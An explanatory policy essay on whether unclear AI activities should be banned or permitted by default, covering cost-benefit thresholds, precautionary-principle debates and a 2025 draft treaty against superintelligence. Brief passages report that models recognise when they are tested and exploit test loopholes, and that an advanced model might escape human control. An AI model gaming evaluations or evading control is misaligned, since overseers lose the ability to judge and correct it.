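# Banning unclear AI activities by default, and getting states to agree on it

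## Two defaults for unclear cases, and why AI produces so many

Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) face activities that nobody can yet classify as dangerous or harmless. A law can treat such an activity in two basic ways. A default ban, which applies to new medicines, forbids the activity until its backers show, or an authority declares, that it is acceptable. A default permission, which applies to new websites and apps, allows the activity until somebody shows, or an authority declares, that it is unacceptable. Researchers and legislators have proposed default bans for the most advanced AI, both within single countries and by international agreement.

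Suppose a university team wants a computer model to read chest scans, and has an idea for a training method that would reach the same accuracy with a third of the computing. The idea isn't specific to lungs, so if it works, a company could use it to build a far more capable general-purpose system for the same money. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a sample agreement between states that restricts methods that would drastically cut the computing needed for general-purpose systems, but allows research on medical diagnosis as long as that research does not advance general abilities. Which clause applies to the team's method depends on what the method does in a large general-purpose model, which nobody has tested.

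Under a default ban, the team must apply, assemble evidence, and wait before it can start. If the method was harmless, this is a wrongful ban, and patients have needlessly gone without a better scan reader. Under a default permission, the team runs its experiment and publishes. If the method turns out to be what someone needed to build a dangerous system, this is a wrongful permission, and it is hard to reverse because the method is already public.

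### The burden of proof, and the forms in between

The two defaults differ in who bears the burden of proof, meaning who must produce the evidence and who loses if there is none. For unclear activities, who loses matters more, because the evidence often does not exist yet. The standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be, is a separate matter. A default ban with a modest standard can be less restrictive than it sounds.

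They also differ in timing, since a default ban works through approval beforehand, while a default permission relies on damages, fines, recalls and orders to stop afterwards. The prospect of paying is supposed to make developers careful from the start, but this assumes that money can repair the harm and that the developer will still be around to pay.

Several arrangements fall between these extremes. With notification, a developer tells the authority what it plans and begins unless the authority objects within a set time. With licensing, the authority vets a developer or a type of project, then lets it work within the terms of the licence. Conditional approval lets something begin on incomplete evidence, provided the developer keeps collecting data. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, adds the regulatory sandbox, a trial of limited length and scale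 that the regulator watches closely before deciding whether to permit the activity. Any such scheme can be classified by what happens if the authority never answers. It is a default permission with a delay if the project may go ahead, and a default ban if it may not, however quick the procedure.

### Training, running, and superintelligence

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights, with hundreds of billions or more in the biggest systems. An automated process called training adjusts these numbers little by little until the model predicts or answers well. Engineers do not write the resulting behaviour line by line, and nobody can reliably determine it by inspecting the weights.

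Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, required about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take the same sixteen chips eight years, so developers use thousands of chips at once.

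A regulator who wanted to hold AI at its present level could allow running finished models (inference, as specialists call it) but restrict training new ones. The line between the two used to be clearer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it use more computing while it works out an answer.

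In most of this debate, superintelligence means AI much more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, but even this term has no settled legal meaning. In September 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to prohibit it. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, uses a lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill might therefore cover a model that is about as good as a competent lawyer, accountant and programmer but well short of superintelligence in the usual sense.

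### Why so many AI activities are unclear

AI produces many unclear cases partly because developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. They can forecast its average error in predicting text, which falls smoothly as training compute grows. But a regulator wants to know whether the model can write working malware, and performance on particular tasks is much harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) lists 28 tasks that did not follow the expected pattern. On some of them larger models did worse, on others results rose and fell or showed no trend, and on a few an ability appeared suddenly. In the lowest count that *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites, only 39 per cent of tasks scaled reliably.

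Chance also affects which abilities a model develops. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed small language models of five sizes, with ten versions of each that differed in their random starting values. Abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned internal patterns that a task depends on. The paper builds on earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that models of the same size tend either to solve a task reliably or to fail it completely, and that larger models are more likely to succeed. The models in the 2026 experiments had at most 410 million weights, so it is unclear how much of this applies to the largest systems.

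But *Small-Scale Experiments* also reports that models with the same prediction error end up with the same abilities, even where nobody could have named those abilities in advance. This conflicts slightly with the findings about chance, though perhaps luck matters mostly near the size at which an ability first becomes possible. If the pattern holds, a regulator who has examined one model can infer much about the next one with the same error. The first model to reach a new error level would still be unclear, and a default ban mostly concerns such models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also reports that refinement after the initial training can shift performance substantially without changing the compute used in that training, so models with similar FLOP counts may differ widely.

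Regulators can rely on testing the finished model only up to a point. Bengio and colleagues find that such testing has become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. They also describe an unclear case from 2025, when several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models anyway with additional safeguards, each in effect giving itself conditional approval.

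A second source of unclear cases is that dangerous and harmless work use the same chips and methods. The chips that run a chatbot can also train its successor. Inspectors can at least measure the connections between chips, which must be much faster for training with the methods of 2025 than for running a model. Methods are harder to judge because their effect depends on the scale at which they are used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that better methods made training about 3,360 times more efficient over roughly a decade, but perhaps only 20 times more efficient for very small training runs. The scan-reading team could therefore test its idea, report a modest saving in good faith, and still not know what it would do in a system millions of times larger. Finding out would require a large general-purpose training run, which is what the regulator is worried about.

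Rapid progress also produces unclear cases, because a legal definition has to name something, usually an amount of computing or a type of technique, and both go out of date quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates of how fast the computing needed for a fixed level of performance falls. For language models, it halved about every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. For image recognition, it halved about every nine months. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a much wider spread, from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year. Even at the threefold rate, after three years a developer can do with one unit of computing what used to take 27, so a limit that once kept out dangerous models may let them through. At the sixtyfold rate, the same change takes less than a year. Definitions that name a technique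 are no more durable, because progress sometimes comes in a single step. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite.

### Precaution and permissionless innovation

The case for stopping first comes from the precautionary principle in environmental law. This is a family of principles that allow or require protective action before anyone has proved a harm. It took shape in West Germany in the 1970s, when the government faced acid rain and a polluted North Sea. Kaivanto counts more than twenty definitions and arranges the main ones by strictness.

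The weak form is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992. Where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The principle does not assign the burden of proof or require a ban. The strong form is the Wingspread Statement of 1998, written by 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists. It drops the references to cost and irreversible damage, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. That amounts to a default ban on anything that raises a threat of harm to health or the environment. A still stricter version, from 2002, also sets the standard of proof, so that the activity may not go ahead until science shows that the damage "will not occur". Kaivanto notes that, read literally, this requires complete certainty, which is more than any criminal court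 demands. No AI developer could meet that standard, even for a tool that reads scans.

A default ban does not require this last version, which critics of precaution often attack. A law can put the burden of proof on the developer and still accept reasonable evidence.

The best-known defender of the opposite default is Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank. Thierer calls it permissionless innovation and contrasts it, in the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, with the "mother, may I" approach. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), by Thierer, argues largely that people learn how technologies fail by using them, so a rule that forbids use until someone has proved safety also forbids the experience that would make the technology safer. On this view, such a rule also prevents an unknown number of inventions, and it can guard against the harms its drafters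 imagined while other harms occur. Thierer would treat innovation as "innocent until proven guilty" and deal with damage through lawsuits, recalls and consumer protection. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, add to this programme "soft law" tools that help industry regulate itself.

Thierer makes an exception for potential harms that are, for example, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic, where he accepts the strictest controls. Autonomous weapons qualify because the catastrophic result of unrestricted use is "abundantly clear". Much of the disagreement over advanced AI is about how far this exception reaches. A strict reading leaves unclear activities unrestricted, because their danger is by definition not abundantly clear. Scher and colleagues argue from the size of the possible loss that even a ten per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and that waiting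 for clarity could mean waiting too long. The argument for learning from mistakes is strongest when mistakes are small and reversible, and much weaker when the first serious one might leave no chance to correct it.

The disagreement is now political. The Sanders-Casar bill would require developers to pause advanced AI work until a new federal department had written safety rules, and to get federal approval before deployment after that. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress. Within days, Thierer and Nicholas Thielman argued in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) that it would gravely damage innovation, national security and free speech.

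### How medicines and digital services came to opposite defaults

Neither default is new, and most countries use both. *Between Permission and Protection* (Larouche and Yu, 2025) traces their history. Since at least the Industrial Revolution, inventors in most countries have been free to offer what they invent, under general principles such as freedom of contract and freedom of trade. Requirements for prior approval developed as an exception, largely through the safety, health and environmental laws of the decades after the Second World War. Because approval is the exception, the law has to define which products need it. It must define what a medicine is, for example, and companies spend heavily on arguing about whether a product fits the definition. If it does, the manufacturer must show in trials that the drug is safe, that it works, and that the factory can make it to a constant quality.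 Supervision continues after approval because drugs can still cause serious harm. An old but still accepted estimate attributes about 197,000 deaths a year in the European Union to adverse drug reactions.

Digital services never acquired such a border. Around 2000, American and European lawmakers also gave online intermediaries broad immunity from liability, which removed part of the control that normally comes afterwards. For a long time this seemed a good trade-off. Larouche and Yu call what followed "risk creep". Personal computers, networks and then social media each seemed a small step from the last, and by the time the effects on privacy, minors and politics were clear, the industry's permissive habits were hard to change.

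AI developed mostly in that industry, under its default. Larouche and Yu think neither default suits AI, because default permission has already gone wrong with social media and prior approval requires public authorities to judge systems they lack the expertise to evaluate. They would rather have firms, authorities and the public talk while an invention is still taking shape. The point about expertise is serious, but it counts against both defaults, because an authority that cannot assess an application for approval is also unlikely to notice in time that a permitted activity has become dangerous.

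### Why the default matters more between states

Within a country, people can correct a badly chosen default. An agency can rule on the scan-reading method, a court can hear an appeal, the legislature can change the statute, and the team has to accept the result. Different countries can also keep different answers. In 2021 the American drug regulator approved the Alzheimer's medicine Aduhelm under an accelerated procedure, while its European and Japanese counterparts rejected it. Nobody had to reconcile these decisions, because each applied only in its own territory.

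Scher and colleagues want their agreement to cover every country because a dangerous general-purpose system would not stay in one territory. But no agency or court has the authority to tell the United States or China that a training method counts as medical research. The draft agreement would create a body to answer such questions, though it could do only what its most powerful members allowed. Whenever those members disagree about an unclear activity, the default determines whether it can go ahead. If unclear activities are allowed by default, a state that wants to continue one can block a ban by withholding its consent. A default ban lets its rival keep the activity stopped by refusing to agree to an exception, even when the activity is a better method for reading chest scans.

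## Weighing wrongful bans against wrongful permissions

Any default for unclear activities will lead to some mistakes, so a regulator has to ask how often each kind will happen and how much it will cost. Suppose that an unclear activity is worth B to society if it turns out harmless, that it costs society L if it turns out dangerous, and that the chance of danger is p. Banning it brings nothing and costs nothing, so it counts as zero. Allowing it brings, on average,

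(1 − p)B − pL.

A ban is better when this is less than zero, which happens when

p > B / (B + L).

If the harm and the benefit are equally large, the regulator should ban an activity only if it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If the harm is 500 times the benefit, the probability of danger needed to justify a ban drops to 1/501, or about 0.2 per cent, so a ban can be right even for an activity that is 99 per cent certain to be harmless.

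B and L count the effects on everybody, including the patients who would have had a better scan reader and the strangers a dangerous system would hurt. A developer left to itself would use a different cut-off. A company that stands to gain 1 and can lose at most 10 before it goes bankrupt would accept a risk of up to 9 per cent, however large the damage to others.

Suppose a regulator faces 1,000 unclear projects, of which 5 are dangerous, and cannot tell which. Let B be 1 and L be 500 (the numbers are invented). If the regulator allows everything, society gains 995 from the harmless projects and loses 2,500 from the dangerous ones, a net loss of 1,505. Banning everything yields 0. The regulator could also review each project at a cost of 0.2, or 200 in all. If the review clears 90 per cent of the harmless projects and 10 per cent of the dangerous ones, society gains 895.5 and loses 250,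 because on average half a dangerous project is cleared. After subtracting the cost of the review, the net gain is about 445.

| Change to the example | Allow all | Ban all | Review each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1,505 | 0 | 445.5 |
| L is 50 | 745 | 0 | 670.5 |
| L is 2,000 | −9,005 | 0 | −304.5 |
| 1 project in 1,000 is dangerous | 499 | 0 | 649.1 |
| 20 projects in 1,000 are dangerous | −9,020 | 0 | −318 |
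| Review clears only half of the harmless projects | −1,505 | 0 | 47.5 |
| Review clears 30 per cent of the dangerous projects | −1,505 | 0 | −54.5 |

With five dangerous projects, allowing everything is best while L is below about 67, reviewing is best between about 67 and 1,390, and banning everything is best above that. In the last two rows, which matter most for AI, a review that wrongly rejects half of the harmless projects still does slightly better than a total ban, but one that misses more than about 28 per cent of the dangerous projects does worse. Since models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, a regulator may not know how many dangerous systems its tests miss.

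### How strong the evidence must be

Kaivanto works out a general version of this calculation with signal detection theory, a method for deciding how much noisy evidence should trigger an alarm. The threshold depends on how common dangerous projects are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the example, there are 199 harmless projects for every dangerous one, and a wrongful permission is 500 times as bad as a wrongful ban (L = 500). Dividing 199 by 500 gives about 0.4, so the regulator should ban a project unless the evidence is at least 2.5 times as likely to come from a harmless project as from a dangerous one. Without useful evidence, the project stays banned. If L is 100, the same division gives about 2, and the project goes ahead unless an objector can produce evidence that is about twice as likely to come from a dangerous project as from a harmless one. Raising L therefore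 shifts the burden of proof from objectors to the project's proponents.

The quality of the evidence also matters. Kaivanto measures it by the gap between the typical test results of harmless and dangerous activities, relative to the random scatter in those results. A test that scores 0 is no better than a coin toss. The review in the example would score about 2.6, which is optimistic, since Kaivanto's illustrations run from 0.2 to 2. If the results follow a bell curve, a test that scores 2 would still gain about 320, provided the regulator chose the best pass mark. A test that scores 1 would lose about 60 after its cost, so banning everything would be better.

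Kaivanto describes the possible outcomes as traffic lights. If wrongly permitting an activity would be far worse than wrongly banning it, the regulator should ban it (red) without waiting for better science. If wrongly banning it would be far worse, the regulator should permit it (green). In between, the regulator should wait and monitor (amber). The amber range shrinks as the evidence gets worse, until even a slight difference between the two harms is enough for red or green. People who don't trust safety research behave as if the tests contained no information, which leaves them no amber range. Those who mainly fear AI therefore want it shut down, and those who mainly fear missing its benefits want every restriction removed.

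Kaivanto argues that AI policy can follow weak forms of both the precautionary principle and its rival, the innovation principle. European industry groups have promoted the innovation principle since 2013, under which lawmakers should fully assess how a rule affects innovation. The weak forms are compatible because both amount to counting the harm from wrongful bans and from wrongful permissions. The strong forms conflict because each rules out any trade-off against one value. Regulatory sandboxes can combine the weak forms, since a trial that usually lasts about six months limits the damage while the regulator learns whether to ban or permit the activity.

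But Kaivanto thinks this reasoning fails for general-purpose AI models. Their uses are too open-ended for anyone to list the possible losses, and the models spread easily across borders. Kaivanto also concedes that interest groups will dispute every number in the calculation. So the method is most useful for something like a scan reader, and least useful for the systems that most proposed default bans target. For those systems, the formula can still show what a person must believe about p and L to favour a ban.

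### The value of waiting

A regulator can ban something now and allow it later, but nobody can recall a method that is already public. The basic rule leaves out this difference because it treats the decision as final. Suppose a project has a 0.1 per cent chance of being dangerous. This is below the 0.2 per cent cut-off, so the basic rule favours allowing it, and allowing it today is worth about 0.5 on average. But if a year of research would settle whether the project is dangerous, and the delay loses a tenth of the benefit, banning it for that year is better, because waiting is worth about 0.9.

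Kaivanto traces this idea to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who in 1974 studied when to allow the development of wilderness. If the land turns out to have little value as wilderness, developers can still build on it later, but nobody can undo the building. Being able to decide later with better information therefore has its own value, which economists call quasi-option value, and building destroys it. In 2000 Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich applied this to actions that permanently raise society's future risk. They found that more scientific uncertainty can justify stricter early measures, as long as society expects to learn. But uncertainty alone does not always favour caution. For harmful substances that build up as people consume, they needed a further assumption, either about the possible risks or about people's attitudes to them. One version is that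 "prudence", roughly the urge to save more when the future becomes less certain, must be at least twice as strong as risk aversion.

Waiting is also worthless if nobody learns anything. If the chance of danger is still 0.1 per cent after a year, the ban has lost a tenth of the benefit for nothing. A ban may even stop the experiments that would have settled the matter, which is Thierer's main complaint about precaution. Regulators may also never return to the question. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey in which 68 per cent of American federal regulations had never been updated. The case for waiting therefore supports a default ban most strongly when the ban allows safety research and sets a date for a new decision.

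The effect of waiting also depends on the default. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) quotes US government guidance, in force until 2023, that suggested agencies consider deferring a decision while they gather data. If an activity is permitted by default, it continues in the meantime and may cause irreversible harm before the data arrive. Sunstein adds that an agency should ideally calculate the cost of delay, but usually can't because of the same lack of information that makes delay attractive.

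### When the loss could be total

Taleb, Read and colleagues argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) that regulators should not weigh costs and benefits where "ruin" is possible. Ruin is a loss that allows no recovery, as when a gambler loses everything and cannot keep playing. For humanity, it means extinction or something close to it.

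One of their arguments is that small risks add up when they are repeated. A one-in-10,000 chance of ruin may look acceptable for a large benefit, but anyone who accepts it once has the same reason to accept the next one. After 1,000 such risks the chance of ruin is about 10 per cent, and after 10,000 it is 63 per cent. A society that approved a hundred such projects a year would reach 10,000 in a century. This assumes that the risks are independent and do not fall as people gain experience, which may be too pessimistic for very similar projects.

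Their other argument is that extinction does infinite harm because it lasts forever. As L grows without limit, B/(B + L) shrinks to zero, so any genuine chance of ruin justifies a ban. They put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity and require "scientific near-certainty" that it is safe.

But they apply this only to the few activities whose harm could spread through a whole system and where a single event could outweigh all the others combined. In their view, nuclear power at a moderate scale does not qualify, because even a terrible accident stays regional and engineers have studied the risks thoroughly. Genetically modified crops do qualify, because they can crossbreed with wild plants and nearly everyone eats them. By this test, a scan reader in one hospital does not qualify, like nuclear power. Publishing a method for training general-purpose models is closer to planting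 a new crop, since anyone can copy the method.

The crop example also shows a weakness in the argument, which leaves a developer with hardly any way to meet the burden of proof. Taleb and colleagues give little weight to the absence of observed harm, because a small chance of ruin would normally leave no trace until it was too late. That reasoning is logically sound, but it means that years of uneventful harvests would count for very little, even though almost 90 per cent of American maize and 94 per cent of soybeans were already genetically modified in 2014.

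Kaivanto points out that treating extinction as infinitely bad also violates the continuity axiom, a standard condition of rational choice. Under this axiom, a small enough chance of a very bad outcome can be worth taking. Anyone who consistently rejected the axiom would have to give up every ordinary good for the slightest reduction in extinction risk. The argument from repetition is more convincing, and it does not need to assume that extinction is infinitely bad.

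### Bans carry risks too

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) makes the best-known objection to precaution. In its strong form, the principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm, so it also forbids most bans, because they might cause serious harm too. Strict testing of medicines protects some patients from bad drugs but keeps good drugs from others. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. When the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban asbestos, some of the likely substitutes were also carcinogenic. Sunstein concludes that the strong form gives no direction at all. It seems to give one because people look at one risk at a time, dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and tend to believe that nature is benign.

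Even the expense of a rule can do harm. Sunstein cites estimates that tightening the American limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion would cost more than $200 million a year and save between 5 and 112 lives. One contested estimate is that every $7.25 million of regulatory spending leads to one death, because it leaves people poorer and so less healthy. By that estimate, the limit might cause almost thirty deaths. Higher water bills could also lead some households to switch to private wells, which may contain more arsenic.

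This objection defeats any principle that looks at only one side, but the B/(B + L) rule already includes the benefits that a ban prevents. It leaves out harm that the ban itself causes, such as the asbestos substitutes, and that is easy to add. If a ban does harm K whether or not the activity is dangerous, it is better only when

p > (B + K) / (B + L).

In the example of the 1,000 projects, 0.5 per cent are dangerous. A K of 1 per project raises the cut-off from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent, so the ban is still better than general permission. A K of 2 raises the cut-off to 0.6 per cent, which makes general permission better, though both policies now have negative results.

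Sunstein's 2003 article calls weak versions of the precautionary principle sensible and agrees that unlikely catastrophes deserve careful attention. Taleb and colleagues reply that his criticism of the principle overlooks the difference between local harm and global ruin. That difference supports a ban only when the ban itself carries no risk of ruin. If the forbidden research might have stopped a pandemic that could end civilisation, both banning and permitting it risk ruin, and decision-makers still have to compare the probabilities.

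### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The rule can also seem to justify banning far too much. If L is the death of eight billion people and B is one life saved, the cut-off probability is about one in eight billion. Almost nobody could show that an activity is safer than that, and a critic can always imagine a chain of events that ends in extinction.

Defenders of precaution answer that a threat must be credible before it is weighed at all. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose work Sunstein discusses, considers only outcomes that are in some sense realistic. Taleb and colleagues dismiss the idea that scratching one's nose might set off a global disaster, because the earth has survived trillions of disturbances of that size. Another solution is to ignore every risk below some fixed probability. Kaivanto objects that no single cut-off can be right in general, because the sensible one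 depends on the size of the losses and the quality of the evidence.

So someone has to judge whether a threat is credible, and critics can fairly say that this brings back the vagueness the formula was supposed to remove. A regulator should at least apply the same credibility test to benefits, because otherwise a developer could justify any permission by mentioning a small chance of curing all disease.

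The law professor Matthew Tokson writes in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that most AI experts in one survey put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent from advanced AI at 10 per cent or more. This is a guess about an entire technology, so the p of a single training method must be far smaller. A regulator who used 10 per cent for every unclear method would ban far too much.

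### When nobody can estimate the chance of danger

It may be impossible to put a number on p. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called this uncertainty, as distinct from risk, where people can assign probabilities to outcomes. But the rule only requires knowing whether p is above the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.2 per cent and experts agree that p is between 1 and 20 per cent, they can support a ban without agreeing on an exact figure. Sunstein calls this breakeven analysis and gives an example in which a ban is not justified. If a new technology costs society $500 million and its benefits are between $600 million and $500 billion, a ban is a mistake whatever the exact figure.

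This no longer works when the plausible range includes values on both sides of the cut-off, as it often will for unclear AI activities. Some theorists would then treat all possibilities as equally likely, which Sunstein rejects as arbitrary. Others recommend maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner illustrates it with two gambles. In one you either receive $100 or get shot, and in the other you receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, you should take the second.

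The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin reasonable only when the chooser cannot assign probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. For advanced AI, the second condition is the hardest to meet, because a person who expects AI to cure a relative's illness cares a great deal about what a ban would take away. Sunstein also warns against maximin where avoiding the worst case is very costly, gives up possible "miracles", or creates uncertain risks of its own.

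Tokson nevertheless recommends maximin for AI, in reply to the blog *AI Snake Oil*, which argues that extinction through AI has no useful precedent, so estimates of its probability cannot justify restrictions. Tokson would split the question into three: whether somebody will build AI that is more capable than humans in general, whether its goals will conflict with human interests, and whether people would then die out. Each part has some precedent, for example in the many species that humans have driven to extinction, and multiplying the three probabilities gives a total. But if each could be anything from 10 to 90 per cent, the total ranges from 0.1 to 73 per cent. Splitting the question is therefore more useful for showing people where they disagree than for estimating p. Even Tokson's conclusion is milder than a default ban. The article supports "meaningful regulation", such as a Californian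 bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers.

### Clear rules and case-by-case judgment

Reviewing every project individually, as in the example, is expensive. A regulator could instead write a clear rule, knowing that it will also forbid many harmless projects. Kaplow (1992) analyses this choice in *Rules Versus Standards*. A rule, such as a speed limit, defines in advance what the law forbids. A standard, such as "drive carefully", leaves that to whoever judges the case, usually after the fact. Rules typically cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to obey the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

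Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 projects use a certain technique, including all five dangerous ones. The regulator spends 50 on studying the matter and writing a rule against the technique, and applying the rule costs almost nothing. The other 700 projects go ahead, for a net total of 650. This is better than the 445 from reviewing every project, even though the rule wrongfully bans 295 projects, compared with only about 100 under the review.

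If review misses 10 per cent of dangerous projects, it is better to ban all 300 projects than to let them apply for exceptions. Danger is now concentrated among them, at one in 60. Reviewing them would take 60 off the total, the harmless projects it cleared would add about 265, and the dangerous ones it missed would take off 250, leaving the total about 45 lower. If review missed only 5 per cent of the dangerous projects, allowing exceptions would be better.

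The result also depends on the rule covering all the dangerous projects. If one of the five uses a different technique, the total drops from 650 to 149, well below what the review achieves. Developers have reason to look for such gaps, and the field changes so fast that new ones will appear even if nobody looks for them. There must also be enough cases to justify the work of writing a rule. With only 20 projects in the same proportions, the rule would produce a benefit of 14 before subtracting 50 for writing it, while individual reviews would produce about 9.

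### What favours each default

Permission by default suits activities whose harm appears early and stays local, and whose developer has the means to repair it. It also suits activities that people can make safer only by using them, and activities whose absence would lead to deaths. An AI system that reads hospital scans has most of these features. It can hurt patients, so it may well need approval as a medical device, but a hospital can switch it off and compare its readings with those of doctors. It could harm only a limited number of people before somebody noticed.

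The case for a default ban is especially strong when the possible loss is irreversible and hundreds or thousands of times the benefit. It is stronger still if the available tests are poor but likely to improve soon, or if a close substitute exists, because a wrongful ban then does little harm. A new method for training general-purpose models could have several of these features, even if a hospital team invented it to read scans. The team could keep using older methods while others studied the new one.

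Some activities could do both great good and great harm. An advanced general-purpose model, for example, might speed up medicine enormously and might also escape human control. In such cases B and L are both huge and the evidence about p is poor. A regulator can narrow the disagreement by banning only the step that cannot be undone, such as releasing the model's weights, while allowing supervised research. That doesn't help if training is the dangerous step, as supporters of a ban on superintelligence believe.

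## Writing and administering a default ban: the 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence has to tell developers, before any superintelligence exists, what they must not do. Campaigners often define what is banned by its worst possible result. Their proposals define artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as a human at most mental work, as whatever AI companies might build that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025) objects that such a ban cannot take effect until the damage is done, when nobody would be left to enforce it.

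This slightly overstates the problem, because a law can forbid creating a danger as well as causing harm. Drink-driving is an offence even if the driver gets home safely. But the police can measure alcohol in a driver's breath, whereas a prosecutor trying to stop a training run would have to show that a model that doesn't exist yet could kill everyone. The developer would deny it, and no test could settle the matter. So in practice, a ban defined by its outcome allows training runs by default.

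The lawyer would instead ban precursors, the steps or features that make the outcome possible. Developers would be strictly liable, whatever they intended and however careful they were. American export-control law already works this way, since supplying restricted software without a licence is an offence whatever the supplier intended. European regulators can fine a company for inadequate data security even if nobody has deliberately broken in. Product liability, another of the lawyer's examples, fits less well. European manufacturers have to pay for defects however careful they were, but only after somebody has been hurt.

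The lawyer's main model is nuclear and missile controls, which use thresholds such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kg over 300 km. Nobody has to prove that a particular quantity of plutonium would end civilisation. For AI, the lawyer suggests equally precise thresholds for abilities such as copying itself without help, acquiring resources on a large scale or systematically deceiving people, though only as illustrations. Vague terms are tolerable in ordinary criminal law because society survives a court's mistakes and because people fear prison. Companies that risk only a fine would treat the law as multinationals treat tax rules, obeying the wording while still doing perhaps 80 per cent of what it was supposed to prevent.

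The lawyer's thresholds are difficult to apply because nobody can test a model's abilities until somebody has trained it. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit what models can do, but if training is the dangerous step, a regulator needs precursors it can see beforehand, such as the amount of computing, the training method, the chips or the research topic. The lawyer regards computing limits as a blunt substitute that companies will learn to evade. The draft agreement therefore restricts several precursors at once and sets up a body that can change the restrictions.

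### How the draft turns doubt into a prohibition

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Their draft, published in November 2025, has fifteen articles and a commentary. They offer it as an example and expect governments to renegotiate the details. An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, governs the agreement and acts by consensus. A subordinate Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, writes and updates the technical rules, and each Council member can veto its decisions.

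Article II defines superintelligence as an AI so capable that "it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which is just the kind of definition the lawyer warns against. The other articles set out the precursors.

Under Article I, each member state promises not to develop superintelligence. Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce it, members also promise not to engage in or permit activities that "materially advance" toward it. Scher and colleagues contrast this with an international protocol on blinding lasers, which forbids the use of weapons designed to blind people but does not stop anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident. They want Article I to cover accidental development too. But the draft does not define "materially", and it adds that the activities are those "described in this Agreement". A state could read this as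 a general duty that covers any new route to superintelligence, or only as an introduction to the specific bans that follow. Article I also does not say who bears the burden of proof, so if China accused an American laboratory of materially advancing toward superintelligence, the United States could answer that China had not proved it.

Article II settles the burden of proof for developers that break the limits on training without explicit authorisation from the technical body. The other members must assume that such a developer is trying to create superintelligence. A company that secretly trained an oversized model to design drugs could not defend itself by proving that this was its only aim. This comes close to the strict liability that the lawyer recommends. The draft lets members respond to such attempts with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on the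 facilities. But the presumption covers only training that breaks the limits, so it does not apply to unclear research done with small experiments.

Article IV limits training runs according to how much computing they use. It forbids the largest, does not restrict the smallest, and requires permission for those in between. For a medium-sized run, the developer must give the technical body supervised access to all its code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China must then be present at the facility and approve the run in writing before it starts, and either side can refuse or demand changes. The technical body can also pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities.

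Medium-sized runs may use only techniques on a permitted list, called the AI Technique Whitelist. A new technique is barred from these runs until the technical body adds it to the list, so nobody has to show that it is dangerous. Inspectors who found an unlisted technique would treat it as evidence of forbidden research. In the example of the 1,000 projects, a rule against one technique lost most of its value when a single dangerous project used another. A permitted list closes that gap, but it also shuts out harmless new techniques.

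Getting a new technique onto the list could be difficult because the most convincing evidence about it would come from a medium-sized run, and such runs are not allowed to use a technique until it is listed. Its inventors can still experiment on a small scale, but a training method can affect small and large models very differently. The draft does not say what evidence the technical body should accept.

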